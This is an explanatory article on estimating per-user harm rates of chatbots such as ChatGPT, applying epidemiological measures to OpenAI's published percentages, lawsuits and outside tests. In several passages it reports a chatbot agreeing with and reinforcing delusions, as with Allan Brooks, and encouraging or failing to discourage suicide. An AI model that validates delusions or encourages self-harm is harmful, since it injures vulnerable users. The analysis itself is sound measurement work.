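# Estimating per-user harm rates of deployed chatbots when exposure time varies

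## From counts of harm to rates: the basic measures

A chatbot's harm rate is the number of people who suffer a defined injury, divided by a measure of how much people used the product. Epidemiology, the study of how often and why diseases and injuries occur in populations, has standard ways to calculate such rates. For chatbots like OpenAI's ChatGPT, both the numerator and the denominator are hard to get. The public mostly sees incomplete evidence about the numerator, from lawsuits, news stories, survey answers and occasional company-reported percentages.

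We can learn little about harm rates from a count of lawsuits alone. OpenAI faced thirteen new complaints on 13 and 14 October 2026. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight came from state attorneys general who coordinated, shared the same counsel and used large identical passages. One was a proposed class action about children's data. Only four were filed on behalf of individuals who allege that the product harmed them, and the advocacy group behind those four had already filed a dozen others. The number of complaints is therefore not the number of injured people, and it has no denominator from which to calculate a rate.

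Suppose the number of reported injuries doubles next year all the same. The product may have become more dangerous. Or more people may be using it, or the same share of users may be coming to harm while more of them (or their families) come forward. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, and Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, both split raw counts into these factors. As an equation:

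reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability

*Exposure* is the opportunity for harm, which here means contact with the chatbot. It can be measured in users, messages, hours or weeks. The table below uses the *user-week*, one week in which one person is active on the service. *Reporting probability* is the chance that a case of harm is recorded. All the figures are invented.

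| Scenario | User-weeks | Cases per million user-weeks | Cases that occur | Reporting probability | Reports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting point | 100 million | 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| More use | 200 million | 1 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| More dangerous product | 100 million | 2 | 200 | 10% | 20 |
| More reporting | 100 million | 1 | 100 | 20% | 20 |

With more reporting, nobody extra comes to harm, yet the count doubles just as it does when the product becomes twice as dangerous. The factors can also hide one another. If use quadruples while harm per user-week halves, reports double, and a safer product looks like a worsening one. (Harm per user-week here covers everyone who becomes a case while using the service, including people who would have become one anyway.)

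Dividing reports by exposure gives harm per unit of exposure multiplied by the probability that a harm is reported. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an index of AI usage with an index of AI incidents and found that usage rose substantially faster. This is evidence that harm per unit of exposure fell only if the reporting probability did not fall over the same period. The incident index is also very noisy because it combines harms that happened, misuse that companies blocked and allegations in litigation.

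Harm rates are easier to estimate for self-driving cars than for chatbots. A fleet that drives more miles has more chances to crash, so crash counts are not estimates of risk until someone defines the exposure, as Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) argue in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*. California has required companies testing self-driving cars on public roads to report both collisions and mileage, so Abraham and colleagues could measure incidents per mile. Mengesha and colleagues note that for most kinds of AI harm, data on use either do not exist or are not public.

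They tried to separate exposure from harm per conversation for chatbots anyway. They estimated that a chatbot encouraged the user, or failed to discourage them, in about 2.4 million US conversations about suicide or self-harm in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, about 1.7 times as many. The conversations in which a chatbot could have responded this way rose about threefold, from 4 million to 12 million. The share with bad responses therefore fell from 60% to about a third, even though their total grew. With rough margins of error included, the model assigned 59% to harm per conversation falling as exposure rose and 10% to both rising, and left the rest unclassified.

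The exposure estimate multiplies estimated user numbers by one fixed share, a weekly percentage that OpenAI published in October 2025. Its threefold rise therefore reflects only growth in estimated users and doesn't capture any change in how often users bring up suicide.

### Five users over ten weeks

"Harm per unit of exposure" can mean several quantities, which can have different values for the same data. An invented example has five users and one harm, a first episode of delusions. Each user is observed for at most ten weeks, and episodes start and stop only between weeks.

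| User | Weeks under observation | Weeks ill | Weeks at risk of a first episode | New case? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1–10 | none | 10 | no |
| B | 1–7 | 5–7 | 4 | yes |
| C | 1–2 | none | 2 | no, then unknown |
| D | 1–10 | 9–10 | 8 | yes |
| E | 1–6 | 1–3, began earlier | 0 | no, existing case |

*Prevalence* is the share of people who have a condition. In the middle of week 6, four users are under observation and only B is ill, so the *point prevalence* is 1/4, or 25%. *Period prevalence* is the share who are ill at any time in a window. Over the ten weeks, B, D and E are ill, which is three of the five users, or 60%. But the table of measures in *Measures of Risk*, a training text from the CDC, the US public-health agency, uses the average or mid-interval population as the denominator instead. Four users are present at the midpoint, so the same three cases give 75%.

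Incidence counts only new cases, so it includes B and D but leaves out E, whose episode started before observation began. *Person-time* is the sum of the time each person under observation was at risk, here 10 + 4 + 2 + 8 + 0 = 24 person-weeks. The *incidence rate* is the number of new cases divided by person-time, here 2/24, or about 8.3 cases per 100 person-weeks.

B contributes only four of the seven weeks observed, because a person can have only one first episode. *Measuring Disease Occurrence and Causal Effects* (Rothman, 2002) gives the rule that the denominator should include all the time in which an event that would count in the numerator could have occurred. If the study counted every episode, the denominator would also include E's three healthy weeks after recovery, giving 27 person-weeks and a rate of 7.4 per 100 person-weeks. The case definition, the written rule for which events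 count as one case, therefore affects the denominator as well as the numerator.

*Cumulative incidence*, also called risk, is the share of a starting group that has become a case by a given time. Two of the four users who started out at risk became cases within ten weeks, so the cumulative incidence is 50%. This calculation counts user C as well for all ten weeks, although C was observed for only two. In a larger example from the CDC text, 2,100 women were followed for up to four years. Sixteen developed heart disease, and most of the others dropped out during follow-up. The average is 1.9 cases per 1,000 women per year when the cases are divided by the starting group, and 2.5 when they are divided by person-time.

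The *hazard* is the incidence rate at a given instant among those still at risk. With only five users, a week is the closest we can get to an instant. In week 4, three users were still at risk (A, B and D) and one became a case, so the hazard was 1/3 per week. In week 8, two were at risk and one became a case, so it was 1/2 per week. In the other weeks it was zero. The hazards also give a better estimate of the risk, using a method that Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I*. We multiply the chances of getting through each week without an episode, which gives 2/3 × 1/2 = 1/3, so the ten-week risk is 67% rather than 50%. This method counts C only for the two weeks of actual observation.

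An incidence rate averages the hazard over all the time observed. Person-time treats ten people observed for one year as equal to one person observed for ten, a limitation noted in the CDC text. A thousand people in their first week with a chatbot contribute about as much person-time as one person who has used it for nineteen years. This doesn't matter if the hazard is constant, but often it isn't. In a study of 825 women with ovarian cancer that Clark and colleagues use as an illustration, the risk of death was high in the first year after diagnosis and lower afterwards. A chatbot's hazard might peak among new users or climb over months of use, and the two patterns could produce the same incidence rate.

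### Why a rate has a time unit and a risk does not

A rate divides cases by time, so its value depends on the unit of time. The five users' rate of 0.083 cases per person-week is the same as 4.3 cases per person-year. The yearly figure can exceed one, even though each person can have only one first episode, because nobody in the table has to stay at risk for a year. Rothman compares a rate to a speed, and a car can travel at 60 kilometres an hour without driving for an hour.

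A risk is the number of people harmed divided by the number of people at risk, so it has no units and can't exceed 100%. It must be stated for a particular period. Rothman gives the example of a newspaper reporting that 60-year-old women have a 2% risk of dying of cardiovascular disease. That figure is far too high for the next day and probably too low for the rest of their lives. The statement "one user in a thousand comes to harm" also leaves out the period.

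When a risk is below about 20%, it roughly equals the rate times the length of the period. At a hypothetical rate of 2 cases per million person-weeks, someone at risk for 52 weeks has a risk of about 104 in a million. For larger risks, this estimate is too high because the group at risk shrinks as cases occur. Rothman applies a rate of 11 deaths per 1,000 person-years to 1,000 people over 20 years. Multiplying gives 220 deaths, while a year-by-year calculation gives 197.

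Prevalence has no time unit either, but it depends on how long cases last. In a steady state, a low prevalence is approximately the incidence rate times the average duration. Suppose one new case arises per 10,000 person-weeks (again an invented figure). About 3 people in 10,000 are then ill at any moment if episodes last three weeks, and about 12 if they last twelve. A company that shortened episodes from twelve weeks to three by getting users into treatment faster could therefore cut prevalence by three quarters without preventing any cases.

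### Harms and signs of harm

The harms considered here are suicide and self-harm, delusions and mania, and emotional dependence on the chatbot. The state complaints that Bernard and Hendrix describe allege that ChatGPT promoted or failed to discourage suicide, encouraged paranoia and delusions, and made users dependent on it. The complaints also cover bad tax advice and "rogue" software agents, which are not considered here.

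These harms need different measures. A death by suicide has a date but no duration, so researchers can measure its incidence, but prevalence isn't useful. Self-harm can recur, so researchers have to specify whether they are counting people or episodes. Delusions and mania come in episodes with a beginning and often an end, so either incidence or prevalence works if researchers specify which they used. Emotional dependence has no clear first day. Epidemiologists often use prevalence for such conditions, but prevalence combines how many people become dependent with how long they stay dependent, without separating the two.

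A *harm outcome* is an injury in a person's life, such as a suicide attempt, a hospital admission or a first psychotic episode. A *harm signal* is text in a conversation that suggests a harm outcome or a risk of one, and that a reviewer or an automatic classifier can flag. Either can occur without the other, since someone may type out a suicide plan and never act on it, or attempt suicide after months of chats about homework. Signals are found in a company's logs, while outcomes are recorded in hospital and coroners' files, mostly with no chat log attached. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. A chatbot that made people more willing to talk about suicidal thoughts would produce more signals but might lead to fewer attempts. The estimate by Mengesha and colleagues counts millions of conversations that contain a bad response, and it does not measure how many injuries followed.

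### Why a chatbot is harder to study than a pill

Chatbot use has no fixed dose, unlike a drug taken as, say, one tablet a day. The chatbot can also change between January and June, while the tablet stays the same, and there is no equivalent of the pharmacy's record of when a prescription began and ended.

The time people spend using a chatbot varies widely. OpenAI said in October 2026 that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that fewer than 2% of them use it for more than three hours at a stretch (Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day*, 2026). Someone who uses it for 15 minutes every day accumulates under two hours in a week, while someone who uses it for three hours every day accumulates 21, yet each adds one user-week to the denominator. A person's use can also change from month to month, so a single measurement at the start of a study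 may soon be wrong.

The product changes too, sometimes within weeks. From figures OpenAI published, Mengesha and colleagues estimate that ChatGPT's default model gave the desired response in about 40% of conversations about suicide and self-harm until July 2025, 80% in August and September, and 92% from October to December. These rough estimates rest on the company's own tests with difficult conversations. If they are roughly right, someone who used ChatGPT throughout 2025 used three quite different products, and a single rate for that year would average over them.

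Epidemiologists call a population *dynamic*, or open, when its members enter and leave over calendar time, and *fixed*, or closed, when its membership is settled at the start (Bashir, Botelho and colleagues, 2026, *Cohort and Case–Control Studies*). Which label applies depends partly on how time is measured. *Point*, an article on whether studies should follow people from first exposure onward, gives the example of people who have taken a particular drug. They form a closed population if time is measured from each person's first dose, and an open one if it is measured by calendar date.

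The choice of clock matters a great deal for a fast-growing service. ChatGPT grew from about 140 million weekly users in January 2024 to about 850 million in December 2025, according to figures that Mengesha and colleagues collected. So at least five in six of the people active in a given week of that December were not active in a given week of that January. Even if the product doesn't change, an influx on this scale raises the rate for the whole service if the hazard is highest in a person's first weeks of use, and lowers it if the hazard builds up over long use.

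## What a weekly percentage of users measures

The most widely quoted figures on ChatGPT users in distress come from OpenAI. Its *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (27 October 2025) gives six percentages for three kinds of harm signal.

| Harm signal | Share of users active in a given week | Share of messages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% (possible signs of a mental health emergency) | 0.01% (same definition) |
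| Suicide | 0.15% (explicit indicators of potential planning or intent) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit indicators of suicidal ideation or intent) |
| Emotional reliance | 0.15% (potentially heightened attachment to ChatGPT) | 0.03% (same definition) |

The two suicide figures use different definitions. Someone who only hints at suicidal thoughts contributes to the 0.05% of messages but isn't counted in the 0.15% of users. Dividing one figure by the other therefore doesn't give the number of messages per person at risk.

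OpenAI called all six figures initial estimates that might change materially as it revised its definitions and methods and as users' behaviour changed. It warned that later measurements may not be directly comparable with these. The categories overlap because some users show more than one type of sign. The company also accepts some false alarms to catch more real cases.

The warning about comparability is serious because a company that changed its definitions could report a large rise or fall even if its users' behaviour stayed the same. In an assessment of 620,699 public ChatGPT conversations, summarised by the medical information service epocrates, 0.21% were related to mental health under a narrow definition and 4.90% under a broad one, with the same classifier used for both.

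OpenAI does not appear to have published newer weekly percentages by early December 2026. In February, OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) gave a new total of more than 900 million weekly users, but no new prevalence figures. By September the total was more than a billion, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a test of how well chatbots reply in mental health conversations. The figures on teenagers that Geo News reported in October measure time spent on ChatGPT.

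Percentages from tests of chatbot replies are easy to confuse with percentages of users. In August 2026 the research group Transluce reported that the newest models reinforced delusions or mania in roughly 2–36% of conversations with 157 simulated users, depending on the model. Many of those simulated users were designed as difficult cases. OpenAI's 0.07% is a percentage of real users, and it would be the same whether ChatGPT answered them well or badly.

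### Old cases, new cases and causes

OpenAI's user percentages are one-week period prevalences of harm signals. They are not incidence rates, because they include people whose trouble began years ago as well as those whose trouble began that week.

Two hypothetical users would both count toward the 0.07%. One has had bipolar disorder since 2010, becomes manic one week in March and writes to ChatGPT about it. The other has a first delusion that same week, after long conversations in which the chatbot agreed with everything, and writes about that. The percentage would be the same if both had been ill since 2010.

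The percentage doesn't separate harm the chatbot caused from harm that would have happened anyway. Separating them requires a comparison with a background rate. A chatbot that hurt nobody could still have a high prevalence of suicidal messages if people in despair turned to it for help. Emotional attachment to ChatGPT is a partial exception, because nobody gets attached to a product they have never used, but some attached users might otherwise have become just as dependent on something else.

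OpenAI also reported that recent updates had made responses that fell short of its standards 65–80% less frequent. This figure describes the chatbot's replies, so the share of users who show signs may not have fallen.

### Why the headlines are about one week

Earlier in October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had announced that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and journalists multiplied OpenAI's percentages by that number. ABC7 Bay Area's *Over 1 million people talk to ChatGPT about suicide weekly* (2025) converted 0.15% to 1.2 million people a week, and The Decoder converted 0.07% to 560,000. The arithmetic is correct. By OpenAI's estimate, these are the numbers of people who show signs in one week. They don't measure how many people start to show signs in that week or how many ever do.

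Gizmodo's *OpenAI Data Shows Hundreds of Thousands of Users Display Signs* added the three categories together to get nearly three million people. This total is right only if nobody showed more than one kind of sign. If the overlap were as large as possible, everyone with signs of psychosis or suicidal intent would also be among the 0.15% with heightened attachment, and the total would be 1.2 million. The published figures are compatible with any total between 1.2 and 2.96 million.

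Adding weeks together causes a bigger error. Fifty-two weeks at 1.2 million users each come to 62.4 million, but that is a count of user-weeks with signs, not of different people. A person who shows signs every week of the year adds 52 to the total. If the user base stays the same all year, the number of different people could be as low as 1.2 million.

### From one week to a year

Suppose that the same people use ChatGPT in every week of the year, and that 0.15% of them show signs of suicidal planning each week. The number who show signs at some point in the year depends on how often the same people show them in more than one week.

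- If the same people show signs every week, the yearly share is 0.15%.
- If each week is an independent draw, so that every user has a 0.15% chance each week regardless of the past, the share is 1 − 0.9985^52, or about 7.5%.
- If nobody ever shows signs in two different weeks, it is 52 × 0.15%, or 7.8%.

The yearly share equals 7.8% divided by the average number of weeks in which an affected person shows signs. If that average is ten weeks, the yearly share is 0.78%.

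The independent draw is close to the extreme case in which nobody repeats, so it is not a neutral assumption even when nothing is known about repeats. It implies that a user who wrote out a suicide plan last week is no more likely than anyone else to mention suicide this week. Suppose instead that 1% of users are vulnerable and each has a 15% chance of showing signs in any week, while the other 99% never do. The weekly share is still 0.15%, but the yearly share is about 1%, because nearly all the vulnerable users show signs at least once.

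The set of users also changes from week to week, which complicates the denominator. eWeek's *ChatGPT Hits 1 Billion App Users As AI Trust Concerns Persist* cites an estimate of 1 billion monthly users of the ChatGPT app in May 2026, three months after OpenAI reported 900 million weekly users of the whole service. The two totals can't be compared directly because the first covers only the app. But a monthly count includes people who open ChatGPT once and not again for weeks, and a yearly count includes many more of them. Someone who uses it in five weeks of the year has only five chances to show signs, so the share of all users who show signs during the year will tend to be lower than the calculation for constant users suggests.

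### From prevalence to new cases

At a single moment, a low prevalence is approximately equal to incidence times average duration. *On the incidence-prevalence relation and length-biased sampling* (2008) starts from this rule to estimate incidence from existing cases. OpenAI's window is a whole week, so the formula also has to include the length of the window.

Suppose each visible episode lasts exactly four weeks, from the first message with signs to the last. An episode that began just under four weeks before Monday morning is still visible on Monday, so it counts in that week's figure. One that begins late on Sunday night also counts. The week's figure therefore includes every episode that began within a span of five weeks, made up of the four weeks before Monday and the week itself. If episodes begin at a constant rate, then

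weekly prevalence ≈ incidence × (episode duration + window length)

When episodes vary in length, the duration in the formula is their average length. The result is approximate because people already in an episode can't start another, but at 0.07% of users the error is very small.

If episodes last four weeks, dividing 0.07% by five weeks gives 0.014% a week, or 14 new episodes per 100,000 person-weeks, which is about 730 per 100,000 person-years. If episodes last 26 weeks, dividing by 27 gives about 135 per 100,000 person-years. If each episode is a single message, its duration is practically zero and the rate is about 3,650. The published percentage is compatible with all three rates, and the highest is 27 times the lowest.

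Leaving out the window would put the rate for four-week episodes at about 910 instead of 730. For 26-week episodes the difference is only about 4%.

The duration here is the time an episode is visible in the messages, which may be much shorter than the illness. The formula also assumes that signs appear in every week of the episode. If episodes last 26 weeks but people write something revealing in only a third of those weeks, each weekly figure leaves out two thirds of the current episodes. The incidence would then be about 400 per 100,000 person-years instead of 135.

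### How growth breaks the steady state

All of this assumes a *steady state*, in which the user base, the rate of new episodes and their average length stay constant for at least as long as an episode lasts. But ChatGPT's user base has been growing, by 1.8% a week, or 2.6-fold a year, as implied by the weekly totals that Mengesha and colleagues collected for January 2024 and December 2025. By mid-2026 growth had slowed, and PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Reaches 1 Billion Users as the AI Economy Takes Shape* put the app's growth at 62% a year.

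When the user base is growing, an episode that began six months ago began in a smaller group of users. Today's weekly share divides those older episodes by today's larger total, so the steady-state formula underestimates incidence. The table shows the incidence that would produce a weekly prevalence of 0.07%, assuming that newcomers arrive without a visible episode, nobody leaves and everyone has the same risk.

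| Length of visible episode | New episodes per 100,000 person-years, no growth | With 62% growth a year | With 2.6-fold growth a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 weeks | 730 | 740 | 760 |
| 26 weeks | 135 | 152 | 169 |
| 52 weeks | 69 | 87 | 106 |

As a rule of thumb, the error is about half the growth during one episode. It is negligible for episodes of a few weeks, but for year-long episodes at the 2024–25 pace of growth, the true rate is about one and a half times what the formula gives.

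Newcomers who are already ill cause an error in the opposite direction. Suppose that 1.8% of each week's users have just joined, and that one newcomer in 200 (an invented figure) arrives with an episode that stays visible that week and for the next three. These people would make up about 0.036% of users in any week, half of OpenAI's 0.07%. The formula would count their episodes as new cases among ChatGPT's users, although the episodes began before these people joined. It's hard to say which error is larger without knowing who signs up and why.

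Changes in who uses the chatbot and how much they use it could also shift the weekly percentage. In a sample of accounts created since October 2025, people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026). More messages give people more chances to reveal a problem, so the share who show signs could rise with time on the service even if nobody's health changed. Use has grown fastest in Africa and Asia, and more than half of active users now mainly use a language other than English.

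### The figures that would give an incidence rate

OpenAI could remove most of this uncertainty by publishing what fraction of the people who showed signs in a given week had shown none the week before. In a steady state, the fraction would be one in five if episodes lasted four weeks and one in 27 if they lasted 26 weeks. Multiplying the weekly prevalence by this fraction gives the weekly incidence (0.07% × 1/5 = 0.014%) without requiring an estimate of how long episodes last. This method also works while the user base is growing, although new users who were already ill would still be counted as new cases.

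The company would need a rule for gaps. Without one, someone who shows signs in one week, writes only about cooking the next and then shows signs again would be counted as having two episodes. The company could require, say, eight weeks without signs before a new episode can begin.

To estimate a rate of first episodes, OpenAI would have to count only users flagged for the first time. If 40,000 (an invented number) of 800 million weekly users showed signs of psychosis or mania for the first time in a given week, the rate would be 5 per 100,000 user-weeks, or about 260 per 100,000 person-years. Strictly, the denominator should exclude everyone who has shown signs before. The count also depends on how far back the records go. In the first week after a company switches on a new classifier, every flagged user counts as new, so the early weeks would have to be discarded.

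Counting how often the same users are flagged would give the average number of weeks per year in which an affected person shows signs. With that average, the rule above could convert 0.15% a week into a yearly share for constant users.

The third useful figure is the average length of episodes, which is easy to overestimate from a snapshot. Suppose half of all new episodes last two weeks and half last 26, so the true average is 14. A one-week snapshot is nine times as likely to include a long episode as a short one, because a long episode can start in any of 27 weeks and still overlap the snapshot, while a short one can start in only three. The average among the people in the snapshot is therefore 23.6 weeks. Using 23.6 in the formula gives an incidence of about 150 per 100,000 person-years, when the true figure is about 240.

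Searching the accounts of people who show signs now to find when their episodes started has a similar problem, because it misses episodes that have already ended. According to *On the incidence-prevalence relation and length-biased sampling*, using onset dates from a prevalence study in this way underestimates incidence. The paper also shows that researchers can recover a constant incidence rate by following existing cases forward and correcting for the excess of long ones. OpenAI could therefore follow the people who showed signs in one week, about half a million for psychosis and mania, instead of all its users.

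Breaking the percentage down by time since joining would help account for growth in the number of users. *Surveillance of the Incidence of Noncommunicable Diseases (NCDs) with Prevalence Data* (2013) models diseases that people never recover from, and proves that the prevalence at a given age doesn't depend on how many people were born. Having ever shown signs is also permanent, so the result carries over if we replace age with time since joining and births with sign-ups. The share of six-month-old accounts that have ever shown signs would be the same whether a million or a hundred million people signed up that month, provided the newcomers were equally prone to problems.

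Suppose 0.5% of users who joined six months ago have ever shown signs, and 0.9% of those who joined twelve months ago. If users who have shown signs leave at the same rate as everyone else, the difference of 0.4 percentage points over half a year implies that about 800 users first show signs per 100,000 person-years. *On Keiding's Equation and its relation to differential equations* (2016) gives a more general formula that also covers cases where they leave faster or slower. Applied to a chatbot, the formula requires the number of people who signed up, the number still active and the rate at which users who have never shown signs leave, but not the rate at which users who have shown signs leave.

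That formula works only if the incidence at each stage of use is constant over calendar time. Users who joined twelve months ago may have spent their first six months using a different model than users who joined six months ago. If the older model prompted more of the signs, part of the 0.4-point difference would come from the change of model rather than longer use.

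## Deciding what counts as a harm and detecting it

OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania depends on what the company counts as a sign and how well its software detects those signs. When the percentage is this small, even a tiny false positive rate can account for most of the users the software flags.

Harm rates also depend on whether a company counts users in distress, bad replies from the chatbot, or actual harm to users. Any of these can occur without the other two. For example, someone with suicidal thoughts may get a good reply and come to no harm, and a chatbot may agree with a delusion that a tester has made up.

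OpenAI measures bad replies with separate tests. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the share of acceptable replies in its mental health test rose from 27% to 93% between the August and October versions of the model. AI models graded the replies. OpenAI built the test from cases that its existing models handled badly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

Even within one category, the definition can be milder than the category's name suggests. OpenAI describes unhealthy emotional reliance as, for example, exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations. Someone who has given up their friends for a chatbot has arguably already been harmed. But the published 0.15% figure covers "potentially heightened levels of emotional attachment", which could include people whose lives are going fine.

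### From a conversation to a counted case

Suppose a company wants to count new episodes of psychosis or mania among its one million weekly users, who send 50 messages each on average. The numbers of flagged messages and users below follow from OpenAI's percentages, 0.01% of messages and 0.07% of users. The other figures are invented.

| Step | What the company does | What remains |
| --- | --- | --- |
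| Start | Collects one week of messages | 50 million messages |
| Classifier | Flags messages that seem to fit the case definition | 5,000 messages |
| Removal of duplicates | Groups the flagged messages by user | 700 users |
| Human review | Rejects the false alarms | 200 users |
| Date of onset | Sets aside episodes that began in earlier weeks | 50 new episodes |

The company could truthfully publish 5,000, 700, 200 or 50 as its number for the week.

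Everything after the first row depends on the case definition, which must specify whether fiction or a question about a friend counts, and whether one message is enough. Epidemiologists often grade cases by certainty, which would work here too. A case could be *suspected* if the classifier flags the user, *probable* if a clinician who reads the chats agrees, and *confirmed* if a health record contains the diagnosis.

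Removing duplicates matters because one episode can fill a very long log. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) analysed more than a million words of chats between ChatGPT and Allan Brooks. For nearly a month, the chatbot had encouraged Brooks's belief that the world's fate was in his hands. OpenAI's own safety tools repeatedly flag ChatGPT's messages in that log, but these flags count bad replies, and all of them come from one episode in one person. A person with two accounts can also appear twice, even after the company groups messages by account.

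### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier makes two kinds of mistake, and each has its own measure. *Sensitivity* is the share of true cases that it flags. *Specificity* is the share of people who are not cases that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged users are a mixture of true cases and false alarms:

flagged share = sensitivity × true prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true prevalence)

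Solving this for the true prevalence gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose the classifier flags 0.07% of users and has a sensitivity of 80%. The table shows the true prevalence for four specificities that all sound excellent.

| Specificity | True prevalence | Share of flagged users who are true cases |
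| --- | --- | --- |
| 99.99% | 0.075% | 86% |
| 99.98% | 0.063% | 71% |
| 99.95% | 0.025% | 29% |
| 99.93% | 0% | 0% |

At a specificity of 99.93%, false alarms alone would produce the whole 0.07%. At 99.9%, the formula gives a negative prevalence, so at least one input is wrong or chance has distorted the sample. The Bristol Vaccine Centre warns of this limit in its software documentation. Sensitivity matters less. With a specificity of 99.95%, halving the sensitivity to 40% would double the estimate to 0.05%, while lowering the specificity by 0.02 percentage points would reduce it to zero.

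False alarms and missed cases can also cancel out, so a classifier can give the right total while flagging some of the wrong people. In an example from the Bristol documentation, 10% of people have a condition and the test has a sensitivity of 80%. The errors cancel if the specificity is about 97.8%. For a condition that 0.07% of people have, the specificity would need to be about 99.986% at the same sensitivity.

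OpenAI describes the problem in terms of precision, the share of flagged conversations that really are unsafe, and recall, or sensitivity. It compares the task to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. (With a specificity of 99.9%, such a test would flag about ten healthy people for every sick one.) OpenAI's post doesn't include figures for precision or recall, or say whether the 0.07% is a raw flagged share or already includes a correction.

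If the reported figure is the raw share of users flagged, a small validation study wouldn't settle the true prevalence. Suppose clinicians check 10,000 users who are not cases and find that the classifier flagged five of them, for a specificity of 99.95%. The 95% confidence interval for specificity would run from about 99.88% to 99.98%, so the true prevalence could be anything from zero to nearly 0.07%.

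Precision offers an easier route, because

true prevalence = flagged share × precision / recall

Reviewers can estimate precision from flagged users alone. In the example with a million users, checking 1,000 flagged users (pooled over a few weeks) would estimate a precision of 29% to within about three percentage points. Recall is harder to estimate. If the classifier finds 200 of 250 true cases, the other 50 are scattered among 999,300 unflagged users, and reviewers would have to read the chats of about 20,000 of them, on average, to find one. The company could reduce this work by checking a larger share of the users who scored just below the classifier's threshold, as long as it corrected the estimate for the uneven sampling.

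### False alarms that build up with use

When a classifier checks messages one by one, its specificity per user falls as users send more messages. Suppose it wrongly flags one harmless message in 100,000, and one flag is enough to count a user as harmed. Each week, it would wrongly flag 0.02% of unharmed users who send 20 messages and about 2% of those who send 2,000. This error alone would make the heavier users appear about 100 times as likely to be harmed.

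This can happen even when nearly all the flagged messages are correct. In the example with 5,000 flagged messages, the same error rate produces about 500 false alarms, so 90% of the flags are correct. But the 4,500 correct flags come from only 200 users, who each write many worrying messages, while the false alarms can come from up to 500 different people. If they do, only about 29% of the flagged users are true cases. A company that checked a sample of flagged messages and found 90% precision could publish a badly inflated number of users without noticing.

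The simplest remedy is to validate the classifier separately for light, medium and heavy users, and to apply the Rogan–Gladen correction within each band. Suppose 0.1% of users in every band are true cases and the classifier's sensitivity is 80%. It might flag about 0.1% of users who send 20 messages a week and 2.06% of those who send 2,000. With the correct false alarm rate for each band, the correction gives the true figure of 0.1% in both. The heavy band needs a large validation sample, though, because a small error in its false alarm rate can greatly change the estimate. If reviewers put that rate at 1.90% instead of the true 1.98%, the estimate doubles to 0.2%.

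Requiring two flags before counting a user is a much easier way to reduce false alarms. If errors are independent, the share of healthy heavy users whom the classifier wrongly counts falls from about 2% to 0.02%. But errors often aren't independent. For example, a novelist with a suicidal narrator will set off the classifier repeatedly. The rule also misses people who disclose a plan once and write little else, so it lowers sensitivity most among light users. Heavy users could still look riskier than they are, because the classifier finds a larger share of the real cases among them than among light users.

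There is some evidence that detection on ChatGPT already varies with use. In an outside test in autumn 2026, researchers posing as teenagers discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's. According to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, none of these conversations alerted the parent. The only alerts came from accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations behind them. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, counts four alerts and notes that some conversations that triggered no alert lasted up to an hour.

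OpenAI disputed the findings and defended its process for linking accounts, according to Tech Times UK's *ChatGPT's Teen Safety Test Triggered Just Two Parent Alerts Across 450 Prompts* (2026). OpenAI also disclosed that alerts can take several hours to start working on a newly linked account. Fowler replies that the testers saw failures well beyond that window. The test involved few accounts and measured the whole alert system, including any human review and the threshold for contacting a parent. OpenAI's prevalence estimates may use a different classifier. Still, if the number of flags or alerts depends on account history, comparing new users with long-standing ones would partly measure how well the system works on each group.

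### What human reviewers add

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the company's review process, mainly for threats of violence. After an automated system flags an account or conversation, trained staff look at the surrounding messages and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, act on it or escalate it for closer investigation. OpenAI says it uses people because automated systems may detect signals of concern without fully capturing what the user intended.

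A similar process covers adults who have chosen a friend or relative for OpenAI to notify if the adult seems to be in danger. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), a small team reviews every notification before it goes out and tries to do so in under an hour. The company acknowledges that a notification may not always reflect exactly what the person is experiencing.

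Reviewers who see only flagged chats can remove false alarms but can't find the cases that the classifier missed. Their review therefore raises specificity, but it lowers sensitivity whenever they reject a true case.

The size of the review team can also limit the number of harms counted. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny group that can't keep up with the disturbing content in millions of ChatGPT messages. If a team has time to confirm 200 cases a week, it will confirm about 200 whether the true number is 250 or 2,500. Reviewing a random sample of flagged users would avoid this problem when estimating a rate, but it wouldn't be enough for sending alerts.

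While some ChatGPT users were losing touch with reality in long conversations, OpenAI's investigations team was searching for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but not yet for self-harm or psychological distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. A trend line that began in that period would show a large rise once searches for those harms started.

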